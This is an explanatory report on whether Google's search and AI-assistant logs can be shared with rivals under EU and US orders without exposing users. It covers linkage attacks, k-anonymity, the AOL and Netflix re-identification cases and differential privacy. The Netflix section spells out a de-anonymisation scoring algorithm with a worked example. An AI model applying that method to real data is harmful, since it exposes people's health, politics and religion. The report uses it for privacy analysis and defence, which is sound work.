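# Can regulators make companies share search and assistant logs with AI rivals without harming privacy?

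## What regulators have ordered, and what a search log contains

Interaction data are the records that the operator of a search engine or AI assistant keeps of what users typed, what the service showed them, what they clicked and how long they stayed. Operators use these records to improve their results, so the company with the most users, which in web search is Google, has the most to learn from. Authorities in the European Union and the United States have ordered Google to share part of its records with competitors, some of which run AI chatbots. The people who typed the queries had no say in this, and some of their queries were about illnesses, debts or lawsuits. Can anyone alter the records enough to protect these people and still keep them useful to competitors?

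The European order rests on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that places extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to give rival engines its data on what users typed, which results they saw and in what order, and what they clicked. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the gatekeeper must anonymise any personal data. Google has offered a dataset since March 2024, but PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that it found only one licensee, who took a small sample. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a binding decision (case DMA.100209) on what Google must share. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google must first alter the data (the technical measures), and the companies that receive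 it must then accept use limits, security rules and audits (the contractual measures). Sharing should start in January 2027, though Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google is fighting the order in court.

The American order comes from an antitrust case in which Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. When he decided on remedies in September 2025, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He required it to disclose information about its search index, share certain user data and syndicate its results, as he recounts in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The user data is largely raw. A passage of the ruling in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*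 describes records that link queries and results to clicks, hovers and other steps the user took. No competitor had received any of the data by May 2026, when Mehta declined to pause the order because sharing was still months away, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported. This report uses "recipients" for the companies that will get the data, which the EU texts call "beneficiaries" and the US judgment calls "qualified competitors".

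### One search, field by field

In an invented example, a woman in Ballina, in the west of Ireland, searches on her phone before breakfast for the side effects of letrozole, a breast cancer drug.

| Field | Invented value | What the operator learns | How it could help identify her |
|---|---|---|---|
| User code | u-48213 | Which searches belong together | Ties this search to all her others |
| Query | letrozole side effects running | What people want, and the words they use for it | May contain a name, an address or a rare detail of her life |
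| Time | Tuesday 3 March 2026, 06:42:17 | Whether interest is seasonal or sudden | Matches the clock in another log, such as that of the website she visited |
| Location | Ballina, County Mayo | Whether to favour local results | Narrows the search to some ten thousand people |
| Device and language | One model of Android phone; English | Which layout fits, which pages she can read | An unusual phone or language narrows it further |
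| Results shown | Ten links, in order | What she passed over | Some results draw on her account, such as directions home |
| Clicks | First link, then the third | Which titles looked promising | The sites she opened have their own record of the visit |
| Dwell time | 4 seconds, then 3 minutes 34 | Which page answered the question | Exact durations work like a fingerprint |

Dwell time (how long she stayed) may be among the most useful fields, though it looks like the dullest. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Ted describes a real session. The Commission paid Ted, a privacy specialist, for advice on the European method, but not for the article. Ted typed "grand prix", left the results in under two seconds and typed "grand prix attack", which is a chess opening. Ted then spent 1.5 seconds on a chess.com page and 37.8 on a Reddit page, opened a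 video and did not come back. Google can infer from this that some people who type "grand prix" want chess rather than motor racing, that the chess.com page may disappoint them, and that a video is a good result to offer.

Google could learn all of this without knowing who Ted was, but it had to know that the same person had typed both queries, one after the other. That link between queries is what a privacy engineer most wants to remove.

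The Commission's April 2026 draft would have required Google to share the time of each query, a device identifier and the method of input, but the final decision drops all three, as Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* notes. The decision keeps the day of each query, and replaces the town with a region and exact durations with ranges.

A conversation with an AI assistant can reveal a lot in a single message. The same woman might write: "I'm 41, I started letrozole in January after surgery in Galway and my knees hurt when I run. I've entered the Ballina 10k in May. Should I pull out?" That message gives her age, her treatment and when it started, the city of the hospital and a public event with a list of entrants. Nobody has to join several records to build a profile of her. Deleting these details would leave a question that can't be answered properly, since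 the answer depends on them. Assistant logs also have a weaker click signal, because she may never open a link. Whether the answer helped shows up mainly in what she writes next.

So far, the European order covers little of such conversations. Google must share queries from AI Mode, its chat-style search, but only the first of each session. The Commission left the terms for Gemini, Google's assistant, to later talks.

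### From a code to a name

The user code in the first row of the table is what makes the record pseudonymised. Google has replaced a name with a code, and everything under that code still belongs visibly to one person. Suppose u-48213 also typed "gp ballina open saturday" and "ballina 10k results bib 212". Race organisers publish their results, with a name next to each bib number. Anyone who holds the log can look up bib 212, attach the name to the code, and read the letrozole query as hers. This is a linkage attack, in which someone matches a dataset without names against another source that has them. Its outcome is re-identification: working out which person a supposedly anonymous record belongs to. (The guess can be wrong. If she was looking up her sister's time, the attacker now believes that the sister has cancer.)

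Anonymised data should not allow this. The DMA's standard is that the person "is not or is no longer identifiable", and removing the name is clearly not enough to meet it. The protection covers only the person who searched. If someone searches for Kylian Mbappé, the European Commission explains, Google has to hide who searched but can keep the footballer's name.

Bib 212 identifies one person directly, but most linkage attacks use weaker clues. A quasi-identifier is an attribute that doesn't identify anyone by itself but helps single someone out when combined with others. Brookings' *Privacy protections in the Google search case* (2025) cites the standard example, Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that a five-digit postcode, a date of birth and a gender are together enough to identify 87% of Americans. In a search log, the obvious quasi-identifiers are location, device and language.

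A common defence is k-anonymity, a rule that at least k people must share each combination of the chosen attributes. Here are five invented rows, with the codes already gone:

| Row | Region | Device | Language | Query | People with this region, device and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | mobile | English | letrozole side effects running | 2 |
| 2 | West | mobile | English | tractor tyre prices | 2 |
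| 3 | West | mobile | English | ballina 10k results bib 212 | 2 |
| 4 | Dublin | desktop | Polish | tax return deadline | 1 |
| 5 | Dublin | desktop | Irish | train to cork | 1 |

With k set at 2, the top three rows pass because they come from two people (the runner typed rows 1 and 3). The rule has to count people rather than rows, or one busy user could meet the threshold alone. Rows 4 and 5 fail. Google could delete them or blank out the language in both. Blanking out the language would leave two people under "Dublin, desktop", but the recipient would no longer know that one of them was searching in Polish. The Commission applies the same rule to the same three attributes, with k at 1,000.

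The rule does not protect columns outside the chosen set. Row 3 still contains the bib number, and a reader can still use it to find a name. But with the code gone, that reader learns only that somebody in the west of Ireland looked up a race result, and nothing links row 3 to row 1. So the table's safety depends heavily on nobody being able to tell which rows came from the same person. The rule also fails when the people in a group are too alike. If both people in the western group had searched for letrozole, anyone who knew that a neighbour was in the group would know what she had searched for without finding her row.

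Query text therefore needs its own protection, usually a frequency threshold, which allows an item's release only if a minimum number of users produced it. The dataset Google has offered since 2024 includes a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide typed exactly the same text within 13 months. This rule would allow "weather ballina" and block "ballina 10k results bib 212", as intended, because the bib number could identify a runner. It might well also block "letrozole side effects running", although that query identifies nobody.

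Losses of that last kind add up, because most distinct queries are rare. PPC Land reports from the decision that, over 13 months, 80 to 90% of the different queries Google receives worldwide each come from a single user. Queries that occur only once or a few times form the long tail, and they are the ones competitors lack. A small search engine can answer "capital of switzerland" without help from Google, as Ted points out, but struggles with a new or ambiguous question whose answer is on a rarely visited page. The Commission tried to avoid these losses by counting users for each word or name in a query instead of for the whole text.

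### Why a chatbot company would want clicks

A language model by itself answers from its training data, which goes out of date. A chatbot that answers from the web therefore also has a retrieval system, which keeps an index of pages, picks the ones that seem to fit the question and passes them to the model to write from. The industry calls this grounding. Picking the right pages is the same problem as ranking search results, and ranking systems learn from clicks. If most people who type a query come straight back from the first link and stay on the third, the third should move up.

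Google has far more of this data than anyone else. The US ruling, as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, found that Google trains one of its ranking systems, Navboost, on 13 months of user data, which Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. In the Commission's view, Google's search data also makes its chatbots better at finding things on the web than ChatGPT, Mistral's Vibe and Claude, even though those rivals run on innovative language models.

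Google argued that chatbots did not belong in the scheme because they are virtual assistants and cannot handle navigational queries, where someone types a site's name to reach it. The Commission replied that the legal definition covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the results take. It added that chatbots do supply links, and that their search component crawls, indexes and ranks as any search engine does. A chatbot with a search function therefore counts as a search engine, and it can apply for the data if it has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and meets the other entry conditions. Mehta reached a similar conclusion on different grounds. He included generative AI products if answering questions on a wide range of topics is one of their principal functions, and he named OpenAI, along with Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, as a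 company that would easily qualify.

In Europe, recipients may use the data to improve their search and retrieval, but not to train the general-purpose model that does the writing. Before the US ruling, Brookings published a commentary on the Justice Department's proposal, which contained no ban on re-identification. Brookings argued that AI companies, which want to personalise their assistants, would gain a great deal by matching Google's users with their own and adding years of searches to each profile. Google is a donor to Brookings, but the incentive is real regardless. The European contract forbids any such matching or attempts at it.

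### Three different harms

Sharing search and assistant logs poses at least three privacy risks, and a safeguard against one may do little about another.

The recipient's own staff could learn who searched for what. Ted distinguishes an employee who looks up an acquaintance, or gets curious about a record, from a product team that breaks the contract to match records in bulk. The employee needs only one revealing query and some local knowledge, while the team needs a method that works on many records at tolerable cost. Contracts, access logs and audits offer some protection against both, because both work for a company that has something to lose.

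Contract terms do not bind someone who steals the shared file or finds it left exposed by a recipient. The only protection left in that case is whatever Google did to the data before sending it. European recipients must encrypt the file and delete it after 13 months, which makes a leak less likely and limits its size. Neither measure can recover a copy that has already leaked, and each new recipient is one more place to steal from. Readers of a leaked file would also include the people who know the searchers best, such as employers and former partners, who need much less outside information to recognise someone.

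The remaining harm can occur without anyone opening the file. The Commission lets recipients use the data for auto-completion, among other things. If a recipient trains a completion model on the log and the model stores some of its training examples (known as memorisation), a stranger who types "ballina 10k results" might see "bib 212" suggested next. Deleting the file on schedule does not remove what the model has stored. The exposure depends a good deal on the kind of model, since a completion model outputs text while a ranking model outputs only an ordering of links. Before recipients deploy any model trained on the data, the Commission requires them to test it for output that could expose the people who searched.

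## Case reports: the AOL and Netflix releases

In August 2006 AOL, whose search engine ranked fourth in the United States, put three months of its customers' searches on a public website. In October the film rental company Netflix published six years of its subscribers' ratings. Both companies had replaced names with codes, but outsiders identified some of the people. Commentators still cite both releases in the debate over Google's data. Wolters Kluwer, for instance, uses them to support the Commission's decision to drop exact times and to keep at most three successive queries together. Like medical case reports, the two releases show that people can be identified from coded data, but not how often this happens.

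### How reporters found Thelma Arnold

AOL's researchers meant the file for academics. It contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 user codes between 1 March and 31 May 2006, according to AOL's notes to the file and the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). In a public statement reprinted in Arrington's TechCrunch post *AOL* (2006), the company said the release covered about 1.5% of its search users in May and a third of one percent of all searches on its network over the three months. Each line contained the user's code, the query and the time, plus the rank and website domain of any result the user clicked.

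One of the codes was 4417749. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006), published in the New York Times, describes how its reporters identified the person behind the number. The user had searched for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", which suggests somebody with a garden in or near that town. A query about homes sold in the Shadow Lake subdivision narrowed the search to one development. Several queries were for people with the surname Arnold, who might be relatives, and "60 single men" hinted at the user's age. The reporters checked such clues against phone listings and found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. When one of them read her part of the list, she confirmed that the searches were hers.

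Many people could have typed any one of these queries. An estate agent might have searched for Shadow Lake, and a cousin in Ohio might have looked up the Arnolds. Because the queries shared a code, the reporters could combine the clues to identify Arnold and then link her to everything else she had typed, from "numb fingers" to "dog that urinates on everything". She had also searched for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", but she explained that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends. An employer who read the log could have wrongly concluded that she was ill.

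AOL had taken the file down by 7 August, but people had already copied it. Copies are still online, and researchers have built new datasets from them. The chief technology officer left, and AOL fired the researcher who had posted the file and that researcher's supervisor, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The chief executive promised tighter limits on staff access and said AOL would look at software that flags sensitive data, such as 16-digit numbers that might be credit card numbers. At least two groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Subscribers sued, and in May 2013 a federal court in Virginia approved a settlement with up to $5 million in cash payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court OKs $7.3 Million Class Settlement With AOL* (2013). If everyone in the file had claimed a share, each would have received less than $8.

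About a month after the release, Search Engine Watch's *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against AOL Over Search Data Release* noted that only one person had been positively identified, though several bloggers claimed to have found others. AOL's spokesman knew of no other case but told Barbaro and Zeller that he wasn't surprised by theirs. One person in 657,426 is not a re-identification rate, because the reporters' article doesn't give the number of histories they tried. They also published within days of the release and needed only one good example, so the number of traceable people was probably much higher. But Arnold was not a typical user. She made hundreds of searches in the three months, while the average code had 32, and a longer history contains more clues.

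### What Netflix published

The Netflix release provides more useful numbers than the AOL release because two computer scientists tested it systematically. Netflix had offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10%. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had made between December 1999 and December 2005, an average of about 209 each. Each record included the film, a score from one to five stars and the date.

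Netflix told the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves in the file. Its reasons were that the file contained less than a tenth of its data and that the company had deliberately altered some entries. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, checked both claims. They estimated that the file included almost an eighth of all subscribers. They also asked acquaintances for their real rating histories and found two of these people in the file. For one, 1 of 306 ratings differed from the real history, and for the other, 5 of 229 did. These are upper limits on the number of ratings Netflix altered, since the subscribers might have changed some themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not tell how many dates Netflix had altered or how many ratings it had deleted.

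Netflix had a good reason to change the data very little. Recommendation systems learn from patterns in each person's ratings, and adding enough noise to hide people's identities would probably have spoiled the contest.

### Why a few rare films are enough

Netflix's data was sparse, meaning each person had rated only a tiny share of the films on offer. In sparse data, a few unusual entries can single a person out. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of 480,000 subscribers have rated a certain blockbuster, one in 200 has rated an obscure documentary, and one in 400 has rated a forgotten horror film. If you know that a colleague has rated all three, the blockbuster leaves 240,000 candidates, the documentary cuts them to 1,200, and the horror film cuts them to three. Suppose you also know when your colleague rated the documentary, to within 14 days. If ratings are spread evenly over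 six years, a stranger's rating has about one chance in 75 of falling in that window, so you should expect 0.04 strangers to be left. Three blockbusters, each rated by half the subscribers, would have left 60,000 candidates.

Multiplying the odds for each film underestimates how many other subscribers match, because someone who rates one obscure horror film is more likely to rate another. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against multiplying for this reason, and instead measured how much subscribers' film lists overlapped. For most subscribers, no one else in the file shared more than half of the pair's combined list of films, even when the researchers ignored scores and dates. Most people's lists also included less popular films, as 90% of subscribers had rated at least five outside the 500 most rated.

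K-anonymity does badly on data like the Netflix ratings because it protects only the columns chosen as identifying. An attacker might know any of the films, since people talk about them at work and write about them online. Deleting the rare films doesn't help either, because together they make up most of the entries. Search logs have a similar long tail of rare queries.

Adding more people to a dataset protects each person surprisingly little. Suppose that every stranger's record disagrees with your colleague's on at least half of your colleague's films. A stranger then matches one film, picked at random from your colleague's, with a probability of at most 1/2, and *m* such films with a probability of at most (1/2)^*m*. Among *N* records, the expected number of false matches is at most *N* × (1/2)^*m*. This bound drops below 0.01 once you know 26 films in the Netflix file, or 36 in a file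 of 400 million people. It is a simple case of a theorem in the 2008 paper, and it is pessimistic because it ignores how rare each film is.

### The matching algorithm

The attacker starts with a short list of films that the target has seen, with approximate scores and dates, some of which may be wrong. The algorithm compares this list with every record in the file.

1. For each film on the list, it measures how close the record's stars and date are to what the attacker believes. A perfect match on stars earns one point, a perfect match on the date earns another, and both shrink as the gap widens.
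2. It multiplies the points by a weight, 1/log(number of subscribers who rated the film), so that rare films count for more.
3. It adds up the results to get the record's score.
4. It compares the best score with the runner-up. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, has to reach 1.5. Otherwise the algorithm reports that it has found no match.

As a formula, with the sum running over the films on the list:

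Score = Σ weight × (e^(−|difference in stars|/1.5) + e^(−|difference in days|/30))

(The paper prints the exponents without the minus signs and absolute values, but a closer match earns a higher score only when they are included.) The researchers chose the constants 1.5 and 30 because they worked best on this dataset, and an attacker could have chosen them the same way.

This example uses the invented colleague again, with natural logarithms for the weights. You believe the scores were four stars for the blockbuster, five for the documentary and two for the horror film.

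| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Your colleague's record | The closest stranger's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 240,000 | 0.081 | 4 stars, 6 days off: 0.147 | 4 stars, over a year off: 0.081 |
| Documentary | 2,400 | 0.128 | 5 stars, 3 days off: 0.245 | 4 stars, over a year off: 0.066 |
| Horror film | 1,200 | 0.141 | 3 stars, 12 days off: 0.167 | 2 stars, over a year off: 0.141 |
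| Score | | | 0.559 | 0.288 |

Most records contain neither of the rare films and score close to zero, so the standard deviation might be around 0.03. The gap between the two records' scores is then about nine standard deviations, and the algorithm accepts the match even though you misremembered one of the ratings. You can then read the rest of your colleague's ratings.

The required gap protects the attacker from mistaking a stranger's record for the target's. Most subscribers were not in the file, so the best-scoring record could belong to someone else. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested for this by running the algorithm on a record, deleting that record and running it again. The algorithm usually found the record the first time and usually reported no match the second.

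### A simulated attack and a real one

The percentages people quote from the paper come from a simulation. The researchers copied a few ratings from individual records in the file, blurred the dates or swapped in wrong entries, and checked whether the algorithm could find each original record.

| What the simulated attacker knows | Share of records it singles out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, of which two may be completely wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
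| Two ratings, with dates to within three days | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, of which two may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

In all three rows the correct ratings are exact and the target's record is in the file. Under the two-rating assumption, the attacker needed on average only about three more bits of information to pick out the right record for the other 32% of subscribers, roughly a choice among eight candidates. The simulation measures how distinctive the records are, not how many people know two of their neighbour's ratings and the dates to within three days.

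The researchers also tried the attack using public profiles on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films, often under their real names. They used only a few dozen profiles because IMDb's terms restricted automated collection. For two of them, the best-matching Netflix record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than two. The researchers could not confirm the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be coincidence. One match rested mainly on the ratings and the other mainly on the dates, so Wolters Kluwer is only partly right to attribute the Netflix re-identification to timestamps. One of the matched Netflix records showed strong opinions on *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Jesus of Nazareth* that were not in the person's public IMDb profile, and the researchers used them to guess the person's politics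 and religion.

Finding two matches among a few dozen IMDb users does not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of those users subscribed to Netflix. Even if all of them had, only about one in eight would have been in the file.

### The lawsuit and the second contest

In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper*, the two researchers complained that the company had called their claims "absolutely without merit". In August 2009 Netflix announced a second contest, this time with demographic data about its customers. In a blog post, *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* (Princeton CITP, 2009), the law professor Paul Ohm urged the company to cancel the contest. He warned that the data might include postcode, age and gender, which is close to the combination that Sweeney had tested.

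FTC staff contacted Netflix in October 2009. On 17 December subscribers, including an anonymous lesbian mother, filed a class action in California over the first release, calling it the "largest voluntary privacy breach to date", according to Proskauer's *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date* (2009). Courthouse News' *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach* reported that the plaintiffs feared their viewing habits would reveal their sexual and religious preferences. AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) explained that the suit relied on a federal law that forbids video rental firms to disclose what their customers watch. On 12 March 2010 Netflix announced that it had settled and was dropping the second contest, so no court decided whether the first release had broken the law.

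The FTC closed its inquiry the same day without deciding that either. Mithal (2010), an associate director at the agency, wrote in the closing letter that Netflix had promised to give any future dataset only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use, and to add safeguards against re-identification. The European Commission has now imposed a similar combination of contractual limits and safeguards on Google.

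### Would removing the codes have been enough?

Francis and Dewes (2026), in *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, argue that AOL could have prevented the attack by removing the user codes and rounding times to the day. Dewes works for DuckDuckGo, which stands to receive Google's data, but the claim holds up in Thelma Arnold's case. Without the code, her queries would have been scattered among 21 million others, with nothing to link her search for a landscaper in Lilburn to her search about numb fingers. The European decision removes the code for the same reason, though a recipient might still try to relink the queries.

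Removing the codes that linked each person's records would also have prevented the Netflix attack, because a single rating could not be connected to the same person's other ratings. But it would have ruined the contest, because a recommendation system has to know what else the same person liked. Search data stays more useful without the codes, because a query with its results and clicks can help a competitor rank pages even if nobody knows the user's other searches.

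Queries are free text, and people type their own details into them, so deleting every user code from AOL's logs would still have left personal information exposed. AOL conceded that people who search for their own names can run a privacy risk, according to *AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill* (Naraine, 2006). The blog post *AOL search records 'research'* counted 260 records that fit the pattern of a US Social Security number, or about one line in 140,000. Some may have been other nine-digit numbers, and one person may account for several. A message on the Interesting People mailing list described queries containing full names, at least a dozen of which also contained an address, a driving licence number or a date of birth.

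The harm from a query that contains a name depends on what else is in it. If somebody types "jane murphy ballina" (an invented name), a reader learns only that someone, possibly Jane Murphy herself, looked up that name. "Jane murphy ballina letrozole" ties the name to an illness. If Jane Murphy typed it, it exposes her without any linking to other data. If a neighbour typed it, it still exposes her, but the DMA protects only the neighbour.

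Besides removing the codes, Francis and Dewes would filter out known identifiers and unusual words. In their reviews of DuckDuckGo's logs, about 1% of queries contained personal information, and most of the names belonged to public figures. At that rate, AOL's file would have held about 210,000 such queries, most of them probably harmless. Neither release lets us count the harmful ones. The reporters in the AOL case and the two researchers in the Netflix case all worked with linked histories, so they didn't need to find out how much a single query would have revealed.

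The Commission allows groups of up to three queries, which fall between a full history and a single query. An attacker would gain much less from these groups than from the Netflix data, where someone who knew two of a subscriber's ratings could pick out the record and learn roughly two hundred more. Someone who already knows two queries in a group of three can learn only the third. The more serious risk is a group in which one query contains the searcher's name and the next contains her illness, because then the attacker doesn't need to know anything beforehand.

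Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, looked back on a decade in which researchers had re-identified people in location traces, card payments and browsing histories. They still saw some use in removing identifiers, because it makes employees less tempted to look up particular people. But they wanted the company that holds the data to prove that nobody can link it to individuals, instead of the usual practice of leaving critics to prove that somebody can. A filter that has withstood every known attack does not meet this standard, because a future attacker may have a better method or a new public dataset to match against. They therefore argued for provable privacy guarantees and welcomed the growing research on differential privacy.

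## Theory: what differential privacy lets a company release from a log

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, is the best-known guarantee of the kind that Narayanan and Shmatikov wanted. It applies to the procedure that turns a log into published data. The procedure must be partly random, and its output must be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's searches were in the log. Someone who reads the output can therefore learn very little about that person that they could not have learned if she had never used the search engine. This holds whatever else the reader knows, including anything in datasets published later.

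### Epsilon and delta

Two logs are neighbours if they differ only in one user's searches. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if this inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring logs D1 and D2 and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[A(D1) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D2) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon limits how far the output can shift an attacker's beliefs. Suppose the employer of the runner from Ballina thinks there is a 1% chance that she has searched for letrozole. Leaving delta aside, studying the published data can raise those odds by a factor of at most e^ε.

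| Epsilon | Largest factor | The employer's 1% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2.3 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A company that calls its data differentially private promises very little unless it states its epsilon. Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues conceded in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (2009) that no rule fixes the right value, so whoever releases the data chooses it.

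Delta allows rare failures, which can be serious. In a log of a million users, a company could publish the complete histories of ten users picked at random and still satisfy differential privacy with a delta of 10^-5, because each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked. Korolova and colleagues therefore advise a delta smaller than one divided by the number of users.

The guarantee also holds no matter what happens to the output after release. If recipients train models on it, combine it with other data or have it stolen, the limit on what anyone learns about a given user stays the same.

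Differential privacy protects only the person who typed a query, not anyone named in it. The DMA has the same limit. If thousands of people search for "jane murphy letrozole", a differentially private procedure can publish the query, because no one person's search determines whether it is published. The guarantee also applies to each "user" as the log defines one, so a woman whose phone and work computer have separate codes has twice the epsilon, which means weaker protection.

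### Noise, and whose data it has to hide

The usual way to protect a count is to add a random number to it. If 1,000 people typed "weather ballina", Google could publish 1,000 plus a draw from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The scale of the distribution is the average size of the error. If each person can change the count by at most one, a scale of 1/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy. With ε at 1, a published figure of 1,003 is at most 2.7 times as likely if the true count is 1,001 as if it is 1,000. An average error of one hardly matters for a count of 1,000, but it would make a count of two unreliable.

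A company can add less noise if it defines neighbours as logs that differ in one query instead of one person's whole history, but this weakens the privacy guarantee. The average user in the mid-2000s typed about 34 queries a month, according to a survey that Korolova and colleagues cite. If each query has an epsilon of 1, the limit on what someone can learn from all 34 together is a factor of e^34, which is effectively no limit. For a log that might contain months of searches about one illness, only protection per user means much. That requires more noise because one person can change many counts, and the noise has to hide all of those changes.

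### Publishing queries above a noisy threshold

Korolova and colleagues were the first to turn the definition into a working method for search logs. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Keep only the first *d* queries and the first *d_c* clicks of each user, and discard the rest.
2. Count how often each query occurs, add Laplace noise of scale *b*, and keep the query only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold *K*.
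3. Publish each surviving query with its count, to which the algorithm adds fresh noise.
4. For each surviving query, take the ten results that the search engine shows and publish a noisy count of the clicks on each. The results themselves need no protection, since anyone can type the query and see them.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each use up some epsilon, and the total is the sum of the three.

The threshold follows from the worst case. Suppose each user contributes one query, and the runner's query is one that nobody else typed. Its count is 1, so it gets out only if the noise exceeds K − 1, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−(K−1)/b). Set that equal to delta, with b = 1/ε, and the result is K = 1 − ln(2δ)/ε. When users contribute up to *d* queries, one person might have typed several unique queries, or the same one several times. The paper's bound allows for both at once:

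K = d × (1 − ln(2δ/d)/ε), with b = d/ε

For e^ε = 10 and a delta of 10^-5, this gives 5.7 when *d* is 1 and 140 when *d* is 20, which match the thresholds printed in the paper. Google would need a much smaller delta. The European Economic Area has 458 million people, so a delta of 10^-10 keeps the expected number of people whose unique query slips out below 0.05 per release. With that delta and an epsilon of 1, the thresholds are:

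| Queries kept per user (d) | Noise scale (b) | Threshold (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 256 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,794 |

K is a number of people in the first row and a number of times the query was typed in the others. These can differ because one person may type the same query more than once. The epsilon of 1 covers only the choice of queries, and publishing their counts and clicks would increase the total epsilon.

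A threshold of 23 is lower than the 30 users that Google's existing dataset requires, but it applies only if Google keeps one query per person. If Google keeps up to 100 queries per person, the threshold is about 90 times as high as the current one. The existing dataset already omits more than 99% of distinct queries, according to Jerome, Francis and Dewes (2026), in *Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility*.

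Google's rule also adds no noise, and no rule of that kind can be differentially private. If somebody opens 29 accounts, types "jane murphy ballina letrozole" from each, and then finds the query in the dataset, someone else must have typed it too. With noise, the query could appear or be left out by chance whether or not that other person typed it, and it is at most e^ε times as likely to appear if they did.

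### What survived in a real log

Korolova and colleagues ran the algorithm on a week of queries that a major search engine received in October 2007, with e^ε = 10 and a delta of 10^-5. It could publish at most about 0.75% of the distinct queries, and it reached that figure only when each user contributed a single query. The published queries made up 10% to 35% of all searches because people type the popular ones so often. That share peaked at about 34% with a cap of around 20 queries per user, but the algorithm then published only about 0.1% of the distinct queries.

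With a cap of 21, cutting epsilon from 2.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of searches covered by the release only from 33.4% to 27.6%, but the share of distinct queries released fell from 0.10% to 0.03%. Popular queries pass almost any threshold, so a stricter guarantee removes the queries near the threshold.

These results are somewhat optimistic because they use a delta of 10^-5, which goes against the paper's own advice for any log with more than 100,000 users. A delta of 10^-10 would have raised the threshold for a cap of 20 from 140 to 240.

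The team then applied the algorithm to a year of queries. When they ranked the published searches that began "fear of", the top nine fears were the same as in the original log, in a slightly different order. They also fed the published queries and clicks to a program that suggests advertising keywords. For shoe shops, it produced 14 to 25% as many suggestions as it did from the full log. For websites about depression and suicide, it produced 4 to 7%, perhaps because people phrase private worries in so many different ways. For simplicity, the team did not cap clicks per user in this test, so the click counts lacked the guarantee that the paper proves, and a release with that guarantee would be less useful.

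### Why a query typed by one person stays out

Could a cleverer algorithm rescue the rare queries? The definition itself rules this out for any procedure that publishes only strings it has found in the log. Let D2 be the log with the runner's unique query and D1 the same log without her. Let S be the set of all outputs that contain her query. Starting from D1, the procedure cannot produce any output in S, because the string isn't there to publish, so Pr[A(D1) ∈ S] is zero. The formula then gives

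Pr[A(D2) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

However large an epsilon the company chose, it could publish the query with a probability of at most delta, and delta has to be tiny.

The same argument limits the release of queries that only a few people typed. Each additional person who typed a query can raise its probability of release to at most e^ε times the previous probability, plus δ. The table uses ε = 1 and δ = 10^-10, as before, with one query per user.

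| People who typed the query | Highest probability of release under any such procedure | Probability under Korolova and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001% | 0.00000001% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.00008% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 99.96% | 99.94% |

The simple algorithm is already close to the best possible. A query typed by ten people has about a one-in-a-million chance of being released, and most of the different queries Google receives come from one person each.

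Computer scientists have nevertheless spent years refining the choice of items to publish, a problem they now call partition selection or set union. Much of the gain comes from people who contribute several items. A user's contribution is wasted on "weather", which will clear the threshold anyway. *Differentially Private Set Union* (2020) therefore goes through users one at a time and lets what earlier users contributed decide where the next user's weight goes. That publishes more items, but going through users in sequence is slow for huge datasets. Swanberg, Desfontaines and Haney (2023), in *DP-SIPS*, instead repeat the simple threshold several times, removing the items they have already published and spending more epsilon in each round. (Damien Desfontaines is Ted, the specialist who advised the Commission.)

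*Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) takes an earlier proof of the best possible algorithm when each user contributes one item and extends it to a different way of measuring privacy loss. *Missing Mass for Differentially Private Domain Discovery* (2026) gives what its authors believe are the first absolute guarantees of usefulness for this problem. Earlier results had only ranked algorithms against each other.

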